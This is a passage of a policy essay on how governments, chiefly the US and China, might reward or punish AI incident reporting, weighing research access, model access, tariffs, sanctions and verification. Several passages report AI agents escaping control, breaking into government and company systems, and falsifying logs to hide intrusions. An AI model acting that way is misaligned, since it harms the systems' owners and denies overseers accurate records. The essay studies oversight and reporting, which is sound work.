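For now, politics limits joint safety research more than the technical risks do. Experts interviewed by VOA after the September summit didn't expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear that he doesn't want to share the American lead with China. But China has been the leading foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author. Any serious offer of research access would therefore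 have to give the Chinese government something its scientists can't get from journals or colleagues.

### The institutes that already work together

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a small joint research programme, could serve as a starting point. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its current name after a meeting in San Diego in 2025, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

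China isn't a member of the network. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues noted that China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Several Chinese research bodies have since formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which could represent them if the network invited China to join.

The network's members met in Seoul in 2026 and completed their first guide to good practice for independent organisations that test AI models. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the guide's advice on choosing tests, making results comparable, getting a model to show its full ability, and keeping proper logs. Anyone can read the guide, including Chinese testers, which is good for safety but means that membership brings few exclusive findings.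 Outsiders mainly miss out on the joint exercises, private discussions and working relationships.

The network could keep more of its research for members without abandoning its purpose. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes promised to share the most relevant results only "as appropriate". Canada's institute has since argued that testers should publish their aims and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test questions about biological weapons and ways to bypass a model's safeguards. Members could exchange some of those details among themselves, but they would do so for security reasons and might hesitate to give them to a rival just because it had reported its incidents.

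A government can easily withhold access to models, as Britain found in the autumn of 2026. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration reversed course within weeks, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

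Washington needed only to ask two companies, so this kind of access easily passes the exclusion test. But Britain, a close ally that hadn't broken any reporting rule, lost access anyway. A Chinese official who watched this would have little reason to believe that honest reports would keep American models available to Chinese researchers. To make research access a credible reward, members would have to promise in advance that a country loses it only for breaking the regime's rules, which would limit what a president can do on short notice.

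Research access also gives other countries little influence over Washington. Sheehan writes that frontier AI safety research is well established in the United States and newer in China, so Americans would lose less if others excluded them. He adds that future breakthroughs could well come from China, which also has more experience with laws that require models to be registered and tested. For now, the main benefit of a regime to the United States would probably be reports of Chinese incidents, which American research cannot replace.

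### Proposals for a joint laboratory

Some proposals would put the most dangerous AI work in a single international laboratory. Scholefield and colleagues review three, which differ mainly in which models the laboratory would develop. The Joint AI Safety Laboratory would develop models that take more than 10²³ computing operations to train, and would research alignment. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, has a threshold of 10²⁴. Cass-Beggs and others propose an "international joint AI lab" that would build models whose risks exceed a level that members judge tolerable.

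These limits are low. The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models from 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times the limit for work outside the Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The United States and China would therefore have to hand their leading developers' main business over to an international body. That is a far bigger demand than telling each other about accidents, so this arrangement makes little sense as a reward for reporting them.

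A laboratory that only did safety research would be more realistic. Bucknall and colleagues describe a shared computing cluster for experiments too large for universities, which could also be used to test methods for verifying how people use computing power. Scholefield and colleagues report that pooling money and talent in a joint research project could encourage countries to sign a safety agreement. Access would be most valuable to countries such as Kenya that have few chips and no leading developer, and least valuable to the United States and China, which have the most incidents to report.

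People often call such a laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics centre near Geneva, but they use the name for different things. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind it. Because there is no consistent view of the organisation's purpose, RAND suggests comparing these concepts using a method that companies apply to judge how attractive a market is.

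CERN excluded Russia over its 2022 invasion of Ukraine. CERN's member states let their cooperation agreement with Russia lapse in November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutions lost access, and CERN could no longer draw on their work. The exclusion didn't change what Russia did in Ukraine, but reporting AI incidents is a much smaller thing to ask of a government than ending a war.

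Large international laboratories are also slow. Bucknall and colleagues point out that ITER, the fusion project that brings together the United States, Russia, China and others, is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. If an AI laboratory took even three years to open, its first experiments might be on models that were no longer in use.

### Nuclear operators who share with everyone

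In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, companies that run nuclear power plants founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow. Its members came from both sides of the Cold War and now include every commercial nuclear power operator in the world. A plant that has an accident or near miss can report it to WANO, which analyses the event and sends the lessons to other members. Teams of engineers from other companies also visit each plant, watch how people work, and give its managers a confidential review.

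The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is probably the best evidence that rivals can share detailed safety lessons for decades. Confidentiality makes it easier to admit mistakes, and operators know that an accident anywhere can turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. But WANO doesn't show that threatening to withhold those lessons works. Its strength is that it includes every operator. If it expelled one for hiding an accident, that company would keep running the same reactors with less advice, and the other members would be in more danger.

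Some members have hidden serious events. In June 1999, three control rods slipped out of place during an inspection at the Shika plant in Japan, starting an unplanned chain reaction that lasted 15 minutes. The plant's owner, Hokuriku Electric, concealed this until March 2007. Japanese operators then admitted to similar failures at other plants, including one at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978. If Hokuriku had known about the 1978 failure, it might have prevented its own.

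Hokuriku received other operators' lessons for almost eight years while hiding an incident of its own. The same could happen in an AI regime that gave every member its research and had no way to discover hidden incidents. American nuclear operators have a stronger incentive, because their insurer considers safety reviews by a national industry body when it sets premiums. This works without cutting anyone off from safety knowledge.

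### Virus samples in exchange for vaccines

In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization's laboratories after learning that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian virus. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesians might be unable to afford the vaccine. Indonesia had more deaths from the disease than any other country, so scientists badly needed its samples.

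After four years of talks, countries agreed on WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. Under the framework, countries send a network of laboratories samples of flu viruses that could cause a pandemic. Vaccine makers that want the samples must sign a contract with WHO and choose from a list of commitments, such as donating at least 10% of the vaccine they make in a pandemic. Companies that use the network also pay towards its costs every year.

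The framework comes closer than WANO to trading benefits for information, but it doesn't reward each country for its own conduct. WHO would distribute donated vaccines according to risk and need, so a country that withheld samples could still receive them. Denying vaccines to its people would be cruel and could let the outbreak spread to everyone else. In 2018 American officials and scientists complained that China had held back samples of another dangerous bird flu, H7N9, for more than a year. The vaccine donations are untested because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011.

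Governments are now struggling to extend the idea to other diseases. WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the exchange of pathogens and benefits to an annex, which countries want to settle before they consider signing and ratifying the agreement. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries want researchers to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries would then have to share their data with no guarantee of receiving the vaccines made from it.

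*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a report for the advocacy group Third World Network, says that in September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex should cover and whether to exclude flu viruses. After another round in November, they reaffirmed that they would finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

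The dispute over anonymity matters for AI research too. A laboratory can refuse to send a virus sample to a company that hasn't signed a contract, but it can't control who uses a genetic sequence that anyone can download without giving a name. AI safety findings are more like sequences than samples. If members want to reserve detailed findings for countries that report, they will need to know who receives them and bind the recipients by contract.

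Indonesia got a better deal by withholding information that others needed. If an AI regime rewards incident reports with access to research, governments may likewise hold back reports to demand more. Keeping urgent warnings out of this exchange would limit the damage.

### NASA's ban and China's space station

In 2007 a Chinese vice-minister said that China hoped to join the International Space Station, but the United States never let it in. In 2011 Congress barred NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China without special permission. Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman behind the ban, was worried about espionage and human rights. Congress has renewed the ban ever since. NASA can seek exceptions for particular projects. But the ban fails the restoration test because the law names nothing that China could do to regain general access.

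China launched the first part of its own permanent station, Tiangong, in 2021 and finished assembling it the following year. The Chinese government had made a space station the goal of its crewed programme in 1992 and approved the project in 2010, months before Congress acted, so the ban didn't cause China to build one. But exclusion didn't stop a determined country with enough money and engineers. The United States also gave up whatever influence over China it might have had by offering a place on the International Space Station.

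China can now offer research access of its own. In 2025 it signed an agreement to train Pakistani astronauts for a visit to its Tiangong space station, and it lent Moon samples to scientists at two American universities. NASA had to certify the arrangement to Congress before researchers it funds could apply for the samples.

Excluding China from AI safety research would probably give members even less time. Tiangong took more than a decade from approval to completion, whereas a capable laboratory might reproduce a test method in months. China could also attract partners through the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping helped launch in 2026 and which Center for American Progress describes as Beijing's answer to an American initiative on AI supply chains. If the organisation began to offer its own tests, training and computing power, countries such as Malaysia or Kenya could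 turn to it if they lost access to Western research.

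## Other rewards and penalties

Governments could also reward reporting with access to powerful AI models, money, emergency help or lower tariffs. They could punish concealment with company blacklists, sanctions or publicity. The same five tests apply to these as to chips: exclusion, replacement, renewal, cost and restoration. China can also offer and withhold things, so incentives could pressure Washington as well as Beijing.

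### Supervised access to restricted models

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding unknown flaws in software that the company did not release it to the public. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to fix flaws in their systems before attackers could exploit them. Anthropic said in May that it and its first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*.

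As a reward for reporting, a member's cyber defence agency could use such a model on the developer's servers. The developer would watch for misuse and could end access at any time.

European agencies already use OpenAI's models to look for software flaws. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found four flaws in software used across EU institutions. ENISA and CERT-EU, which protects those institutions, also reviewed 27 software projects with several frontier models. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in reporting good results, but the maintainers had no obvious reason to confirm flaws that weren't there.

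Developers and governments can withhold access quickly. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Glasswing included no Chinese institutions and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request to use Mythos. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with added safeguards. Anthropic then withdrew Fable from all public use. Two weeks later, officials let it supply Mythos to some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

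It is harder to withhold the benefits from an excluded country, because software fixes spread across borders. The Polish agency CERT Polska used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software that runs MikroTik's routers. MikroTik then released fixes, which protect its customers whether or not their countries report incidents. An excluded country mostly loses the chance to check software that only it uses.

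Withholding access also has a drawback. Security leaders urged Washington to lift the export controls on models like Mythos because the limits put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

Beijing might not want this reward. India's cyber emergency team, CERT-In, recently got access to Mythos but uses it only for small experiments, because it is wary of exposing sensitive government data to a model on someone else's servers. The Indian Express also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping America's National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. A Chinese agency would have far more reason than an Indian one to keep its code away from an American company. Few politicians in Washington would support the offer either.

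### How a lead in models runs out

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. A country that loses access to a closed model can therefore expect to download a similar one a few months later. American developers may have released a better closed model by then, so the country would still be behind, but only by a few months.

Those four months can matter in cyber defence, because an attacker with the newer model could find flaws that the excluded country can't yet see. But being four months behind is a much weaker threat than losing a technology the country couldn't get any other way. If the gap shrank to a few weeks, access would be worth very little as a reward, even if American companies still had the best models.

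A lead in models can also stop mattering before a rival catches up. For example, once a free model finds nearly all the flaws in a bank's software, a better model adds little. Chip leverage can end the same way, but a rival needs years to catch up in chips and only months in models.

Free Chinese models may become a less useful substitute for cyber work. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson, Bloomberg) reports that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of their latest models, and that Alibaba released its newest Qwen model without the weights. A country that relies on downloads could then fall further behind in cyber defence than Epoch AI's general figure suggests. This would strengthen American leverage over Malaysia more than over China, because the Chinese government could still ask its own developers for the full versions.

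### Sharing AI with countries that don't develop it

Countries such as Kenya may care more about affording AI than about having the latest model. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues, defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. In a summary of the report, Clare, Manning and Dennis describe three approaches: sharing resources, access or profits. A reporting regime could use any of them, for example by giving members computing power, subsidised use of a model, or a share of developers' earnings.

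*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international body, called a Frontier AI Collaborative, that would acquire or develop AI systems and distribute them to people the market serves badly. It would pool money from member states and development programmes.

The best evidence that this could work comes from the ozone treaty, which China and India joined after its members agreed to help developing countries pay. But their joining is not evidence that countries would report honestly.

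Benefit sharing could also strengthen other countries' incentives to report. If help with AI persuaded countries that host foreign data centres, such as Malaysia, to investigate and report incidents there, Chinese and American developers would find it harder to hide them.

The main weakness is that the donor may be unwilling to stop sharing benefits. GovAI's report lists inclusive growth and technological self-determination among the usual reasons for benefit sharing, and neither justifies cutting off a poor country because one of its ministries missed a deadline.

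The United States also has commercial and political reasons not to cut off a country for poor reporting. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, describes an American policy of getting as much of the world as possible to use American models on American hardware, partly to keep leverage over AI. Cutting off a country would lose the United States some of that influence, and China could supply its own models instead. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, argue that US–China rivalry strongly affects how AI's benefits spread. A country that can turn to either supplier has less to lose if one of them cuts it off.

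### Help during an incident

A member that reported an emergency could get engineers, logs from the developer, or a frontier model to examine the affected systems. There is a precedent in the two conventions on nuclear accidents that governments adopted in 1986, one on early notification and one that lets a country ask for assistance.

Help with an incident has an advantage over all the other rewards, because a country has to disclose the incident to get it. Members don't need to judge whether the country has reported honestly in the past. If an escaped agent is spreading through a country's hospitals and its own experts can't stop it, the offer of help gives the country an immediate reason to report the incident.

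The help can be effective. CERT Polska confirmed that MikroTik's fixes prevented attacks it had already observed. Ukraine's digital ministry is also using OpenAI's tools to find and fix flaws in civilian systems that are under persistent attack.

A laboratory that has already contained an accident doesn't need emergency help, so offering help would not encourage the reporting of near misses. Beijing would also hesitate to let American engineers into a Chinese network. Emergency help should therefore be part of the unconditional emergency channel, which is open even to a country that has hidden an earlier incident.

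### Tariff relief

Tariffs affect far more companies than AI rules do, and a government can raise or lower them in small steps. If trade stays the same, each percentage point cut from the tariff on US$30 billion of goods saves importers about US$300 million a year, which is probably much more than a reporting office would cost.

The current US–China talks show how hard it would be to use tariff relief as a reward. CNA's *China, US agree to AI dialogue, tariff cuts* (2026) reports that after the September 2026 summit, the two governments announced both the AI incident channel and tariff cuts on US$30 billion of goods in each direction. Their new Board of Trade, which will work out the details, held its first meeting on 13 November.

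The cuts were not yet final. The Business Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting in Shenzhen* (2026) reports that Beijing called them a prerequisite for buying more American farm goods. China had agreed to buy US$17 billion of these goods a year, excluding soybeans, but its purchases were heading for a seven-year low. Each side had a reason to blame the other for the delay.

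If incident reporting were added to this bargain, Chinese officials might not know whether they had lost a tariff cut because of a hidden accident or a dispute over soybeans. They also couldn't count on keeping the cut, because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An American investigation into excess manufacturing capacity could also bring new tariffs.

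George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the newspaper that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. Negotiators who want quick results may therefore leave out incident reporting. Tariff relief would work better as a small, separate concession with its own written conditions, but neither government has proposed this.

### Blacklists, investment limits and sanctions

A blacklist stops companies from supplying a named firm without a licence. In 2017 the Chinese telecoms company ZTE admitted breaking American sanctions on Iran and told officials it had disciplined the employees involved. The US Commerce Department found that the claim about discipline was false, and in April 2018 it banned American companies from supplying ZTE. ZTE stopped its main operations within weeks.

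Commerce lifted the ban in July, after ZTE paid US$1 billion, put another US$400 million in escrow, replaced its board and accepted outside compliance monitors. The case is unusually good evidence for an incident reporting regime because ZTE was punished for lying to a regulator and regained access by changing its conduct. But Trump had intervened on ZTE's behalf during trade talks with Xi, so companies also learned that politics could shorten a penalty.

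Huawei's case is less encouraging. The United States has kept it on a blacklist since 2019, and the company responded by developing its own chips and software.

Investment limits work more slowly, by keeping foreign money and buyers away from a country's AI companies. They would put little pressure on Beijing, which is itself blocking some foreign buyers. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) says similar deals would need a Chinese licence under proposed export rules. Chinese developers can also raise money at home or in Hong Kong.

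Financial sanctions can do much more damage. In 2005 the US Treasury accused Banco Delta Asia, a bank in Macau, of laundering money for North Korea. Macau's authorities froze about US$25 million of North Korean money, and other banks became wary of dealing with the country. North Korea then stayed away from nuclear talks for about a year and tested a nuclear weapon. It shut down its main reactor in July 2007, a month after getting the money back.

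The sanctions clearly mattered to North Korea, and lifting them helped restart cooperation, but they had also stopped the talks they might have helped. Sanctions on a major Chinese bank would also risk stopping talks, and could disrupt trade around the world. A government would be very unlikely to accept those consequences over a missing incident report, so Beijing has little reason to fear such sanctions.

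### Naming those who hide incidents

Publicity is a much easier penalty to impose. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI didn't tell the authorities until September, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, and on 10 November his government published 18 recommendations, including mandatory reporting of dangerous AI behaviour.

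Australia needed no other country's permission to do this, and it lost no trade. But naming a company that reports late can discourage others from coming forward. A government can reduce this risk by criticising the delay and giving credit for the disclosure.

Naming a country is harder. Russia denied that its plants had released ruthenium, and a government that controls its press can make the same kind of denial to its own public. Members also need evidence they can publish. If American intelligence learned of a Chinese accident by spying on the laboratory, an announcement could reveal how it found out, so officials might prefer to say nothing. Naming probably works best when outside researchers find the evidence, as they did with China's illegal CFC emissions.

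### What China can withhold

China's strongest leverage over the United States comes from minerals. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in retaliation for expanded US chip controls. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and mines 36% of its antimony. China's export controls helped make Washington back down in the 2025 trade war.

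Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025. On 24 November 2026, days after the new American chip rule took effect, Beijing extended the suspension to match the rest of the trade truce. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China still had a "re-escalation switch" if Washington's next chip restrictions went further.

In principle, China could use minerals to get the United States to report AI incidents, perhaps by promising steady supplies as long as Washington followed the rules. Mineral leverage can also run out, because each threat to cut off supplies makes new mines and refineries a better investment, though they take years to build.

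Beijing can also put pressure on American multinationals in China through regulatory reviews and limits on market access. American AI developers sell almost nothing there, so the losses would fall on other companies, such as Boeing, which has just won an order for 50 aircraft from a Chinese airline. Boeing has no AI laboratory, and so no AI accidents to disclose, but it could lobby the White House to get OpenAI's accidents reported.

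China's open-weight models give it influence over everyone who builds on them. Under rules proposed in October 2026, Chinese developers would need licences to export the core technology of very large or world-leading models. ChinaTalk found only four Chinese models above one of the thresholds, two trillion parameters, but other developers' next releases could well cross it.

China's proposed AI export curbs are partial. They exempt technology that is already public and promise simpler licensing for open-source exports. Foreign customers could also keep using restricted models through apps and websites, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). To deny an open-weight model to the United States, China would have to stop publishing it for everyone, including the countries it wants to win over.

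### Does mutual dependence make a regime steadier?

When each country can hurt the other, both have a reason to keep disputes small. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* describes two leaders determined to avoid a confrontation that would damage their own economies. China's response to the November chip rule supports this. China threatened countermeasures, but it let mineral exports continue and still discussed AI in Shenzhen.

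The same caution would make each country reluctant to punish the other for hiding an incident. If American officials found that a Chinese laboratory had concealed an AI agent's escape, they would have to decide whether punishing China was worth the risk of losing gallium. Chinese officials would face a similar choice over an American accident. Mutual dependence may therefore keep both countries in a regime but make them less afraid to break its rules.

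It also depends on leaders who want calm. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and political changes in Washington among the threats to the relationship. Any of these could also disrupt incident reporting if the governments had tied it to the rest of the relationship.

Linking reporting to more deals can weaken the incentive to report, as an extension of the earlier invented example shows. There, the expected loss from hiding an incident fell from 13.5 to 8.8 when a steady benefit of 5 carried a one-in-twenty yearly risk of ending. Suppose the same benefit comes equally from three deals, on tariffs, models and minerals, each with its own one-in-twenty yearly chance of collapse. If the failure of any one ends the whole regime, the expected loss falls to about 5.1. If the country can keep the remaining benefits, or leave once they no longer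 outweigh the burden of reporting, the expected loss is about 7.

Both are well below the 12 that the country saves by hiding the incident. Another deal helps only if it adds enough value to offset the added risk of failure, and it does less harm if the other deals can continue without it.

The ratings below are judgements about how well each incentive passes the five tests. They assume the country under pressure is China, except for benefit sharing, which is for countries without leading developers, and the last row, which concerns the United States. "Strong" under replacement means the country would struggle to get the benefit elsewhere.

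| Incentive | Exclusion | Replacement | Renewal | Cost | Restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Medium: smuggling | Medium and falling | Strong if rented, weaker if sold | Medium: lost sales | Weak: policy keeps changing |
| AI product markets | Medium: open weights escape | Medium: other markets | Strong | Medium: retaliation | Medium: untested |
| Research access | Medium: findings spread | Weak: months to reproduce | Strong | Weak: accidents spread | Medium: depends on politics |
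| Supervised model access | Medium: fixes spread | Medium: a few months behind | Strong | Medium: weaker defenders | Weak: little support in Washington |
| Benefit sharing | Strong | Medium: rival suppliers | Strong | Medium: lost influence | Strong |
| Help during an incident | Strong | Medium: own experts | Weak: emergencies only | Weak: harm spreads | Strong |
| Tariff relief | Strong | Medium: other buyers | Strong | Medium: retaliation | Medium: deals stall |
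| Company blacklists | Strong | Medium: falls over time | Medium | Medium: retaliation | Medium: ZTE returned, Huawei didn't |
| Investment limits | Medium | Weak: other investors | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Financial sanctions | Strong | Medium: falls with use | Strong | Weak: global disruption | Weak: hard to lift |
| Public naming | Medium: denial | Medium | Weak: attention fades | Strong | Medium |
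| China's minerals | Medium: resale | Medium: new mines take years | Strong | Medium: retaliation | Medium: short suspensions |

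## How access could be tied to compliance in practice

Parts of a system for tying access to reporting already exist. The European Union can demand documents from AI developers, Australia is writing a reporting law, and think tanks have proposed joint reviews for the United States and China. But nobody has published a full procedure for withdrawing a benefit after a missed report and later restoring it. The deadlines and penalties below are therefore illustrations unless they come from a named proposal or law.

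### Four duties that outsiders can check

Market access can depend on narrow duties that leave evidence, but not on a promise to "report honestly", because nobody outside a country can see whether it has kept that promise.

| Duty | What other countries can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A domestic law that makes developers report incidents | The text, the office that receives reports, and any fines | Officials who look away |
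| A staffed contact point | Whether someone competent answers a test call | Staff who never hear about incidents |
| Notice on time | The date of the notice against the date the developer found out | Incidents that nobody reports |
| Answers to follow-up questions | Whether an answer arrived and fits the evidence | False answers that fit |

The reporting law needs a trigger that leaves little room for argument, unlike those in existing laws. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, note that Illinois will join New York in requiring reports within 72 hours from the start of 2027. But both states use essentially the same narrow definition of a reportable incident as California, and no AI agent's escape so far has clearly met it. They also argue that the Hugging Face break-in may not count as a serious incident under the EU's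 AI Act, because it caused no death, serious damage or failure of critical infrastructure. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be.

These disputes arise because reporting under these laws depends on how much harm an incident did. A law could instead list reportable events, such as an AI agent entering a computer system without the owner's permission. Australia may take this approach. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes a government review that recommends considering mandatory, time-bound reports of "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents", a phrase that would cover an intrusion that caused no harm.

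Members could test a contact point by calling it at odd hours. Karson and Koh want American and Chinese officials to use their channel for regular non-emergency exchanges so that it works in a crisis. They suggest an AI Risk Reduction Center, similar to the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, with a director from the State Department and a deputy from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Joint exercises would test more than a phone call does, and Zeng and colleagues list the lack of them among the most evident gaps in current arrangements.

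A reporting deadline that starts at discovery rewards developers that don't look for incidents, so members could require them to search. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs. Both companies found intrusions they hadn't known about.

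Whenever a member country reported a new kind of failure, a regime could require developers in the other member countries to search their own logs for it and state by a fixed date what they had found. Developers would be free to answer that they had found nothing. If that later proved untrue, members could point to a specific false statement, which is easier to prove than a general failure to speak up.

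Karson and Koh suggest a standard notification template for follow-up questions that draws on existing work, including a reporting framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. A template makes unanswered questions easy to spot.

A determined government could meet all four duties and still conceal an incident. It would have to hide the incident from its own reporting office or get the office to lie, and either way more people would know something was wrong.

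### How hidden incidents come to light

Victims don't always notice an intrusion promptly. Hugging Face detected the attack on its own systems, but Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, missed one for almost three months. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why.

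Outside testers and journalists can help reveal incidents. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, so people outside Google could have known. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment, according to Fischer and Presta. Security firms can also reconstruct an attack from the damage it caused. Hugging Face identified about 17,600 actions by its attackers, and investigators may be able to tell from such a long record that the intruder was an AI agent.

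Insiders know the most about what developers are doing, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists whistleblower protection as one of four ways to check developers' claims, alongside audits, software and hardware. California's SB 53 protects some AI employees who report dangers. A Chinese engineer would take a much bigger risk. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new illness, later identified as COVID-19. The authorities withdrew the reprimand after his death, but an engineer who contacted a foreign inspector could be punished far more severely.

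Other governments may learn of an incident through spying, or because the AI system was running in a data centre on their territory. They may have good reasons not to say how they know.

All these routes work better in some countries than in others. According to Punto Informatico, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta as developers whose agents had escaped control. All four are American-owned. Chinese laboratories may have had fewer such accidents or may have disclosed a smaller share of them, and outsiders can't tell which.

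The earlier invented example shows why a country might report an incident but hide a near miss. With a steady benefit of 5 a year, the country reported an incident only if the chance of discovery was at least about 0.45. Suppose an incident could come to light in four independent ways, through a victim, a whistleblower, a journalist or a foreign government, each with a 0.15 chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.85⁴, or about 0.48, so the country reports. A near miss has no victim, so the chance falls to 1 − 0.85³, or about 0.39, and the country hides it. The real figure would be lower still, because the routes aren't independent. Journalists, for example, often learn from whistleblowers.

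Technology could raise these odds. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions audit trails that are hard to falsify, which would matter a great deal because agents falsified logs in the Hugging Face attack. The Board thinks inspectors could soon verify how much computing power a developer uses, where the chips are, and whether the developer follows its declared safety procedures. Inspectors can't yet reliably verify a model's inner workings.

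Building checks into the chips is more speculative. Experts' estimates of what it would take range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Even perfect records of computing power wouldn't show that an agent had briefly escaped and that staff had deleted it. If a laboratory contains an accident within an hour, controls the logs and has only a few loyal witnesses, the accident will probably remain undetectable for years.

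### Who would judge

Somebody has to decide whether a country has failed in its duties. If each state judges for itself, it can act quickly and use secret intelligence. But the United States would find China in breach, China would say the same of the United States, and a third country such as Malaysia would have no way to know which to believe.

A joint commission would at least make them compare evidence. The dialogue that Godek and Elmgren propose would include consultation and review after an incident, and could grow into such a body. A commission of two rivals can clear up misunderstandings, but it deadlocks over deliberate violations. The United States and the Soviet Union had one for their arms control treaties, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private from 1973 and settled some smaller complaints. But when American satellites spotted an illegal radar near Krasnoyarsk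 in 1983, the Soviet side denied the breach for six years.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran avoided deadlock by having more members on its commission. The eight members were Iran, the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. If Iran refused to let inspectors into a suspicious site, five votes could decide the matter, so the five Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China. China would be very unlikely to accept that arrangement for its own laboratories.

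A technical panel could establish the facts without deciding the penalty. The European Commission already works this way. Its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after a panel of independent scientists, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, advised it to. OpenAI also let METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, investigate the Hugging Face attack. For a reporting regime, the United States and China could each name a third of the panel, and those experts could choose the rest from other countries.

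An international body would have more authority, but a country can still reject its findings. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has inspected nuclear sites for decades, declared Iran in breach of its obligations by 19 votes to 3. China and Russia voted against, and Iran called the decision political. An AI body would start with less experience and fewer agreed methods than the IAEA. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also recognises that finding an auditor every party trusts can be hard.

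Rivals will therefore reject each other's verdicts, and probably a neutral panel's too. This does limited damage, because members can withdraw the benefits they grant without the accused country's agreement, though they do need each other's. The EU can end a privilege despite a Chinese denial, but European officials may hesitate if the only evidence comes from Washington. The panel's findings would mainly be for these third countries, whose markets are worth the most to both rivals.

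The four duties also give the panel simpler questions. It has to decide whether anyone answered a test call, whether a notice arrived by the deadline, and whether a written answer is consistent with the logs, without having to judge whether China is honest.

### From a query to a lost market

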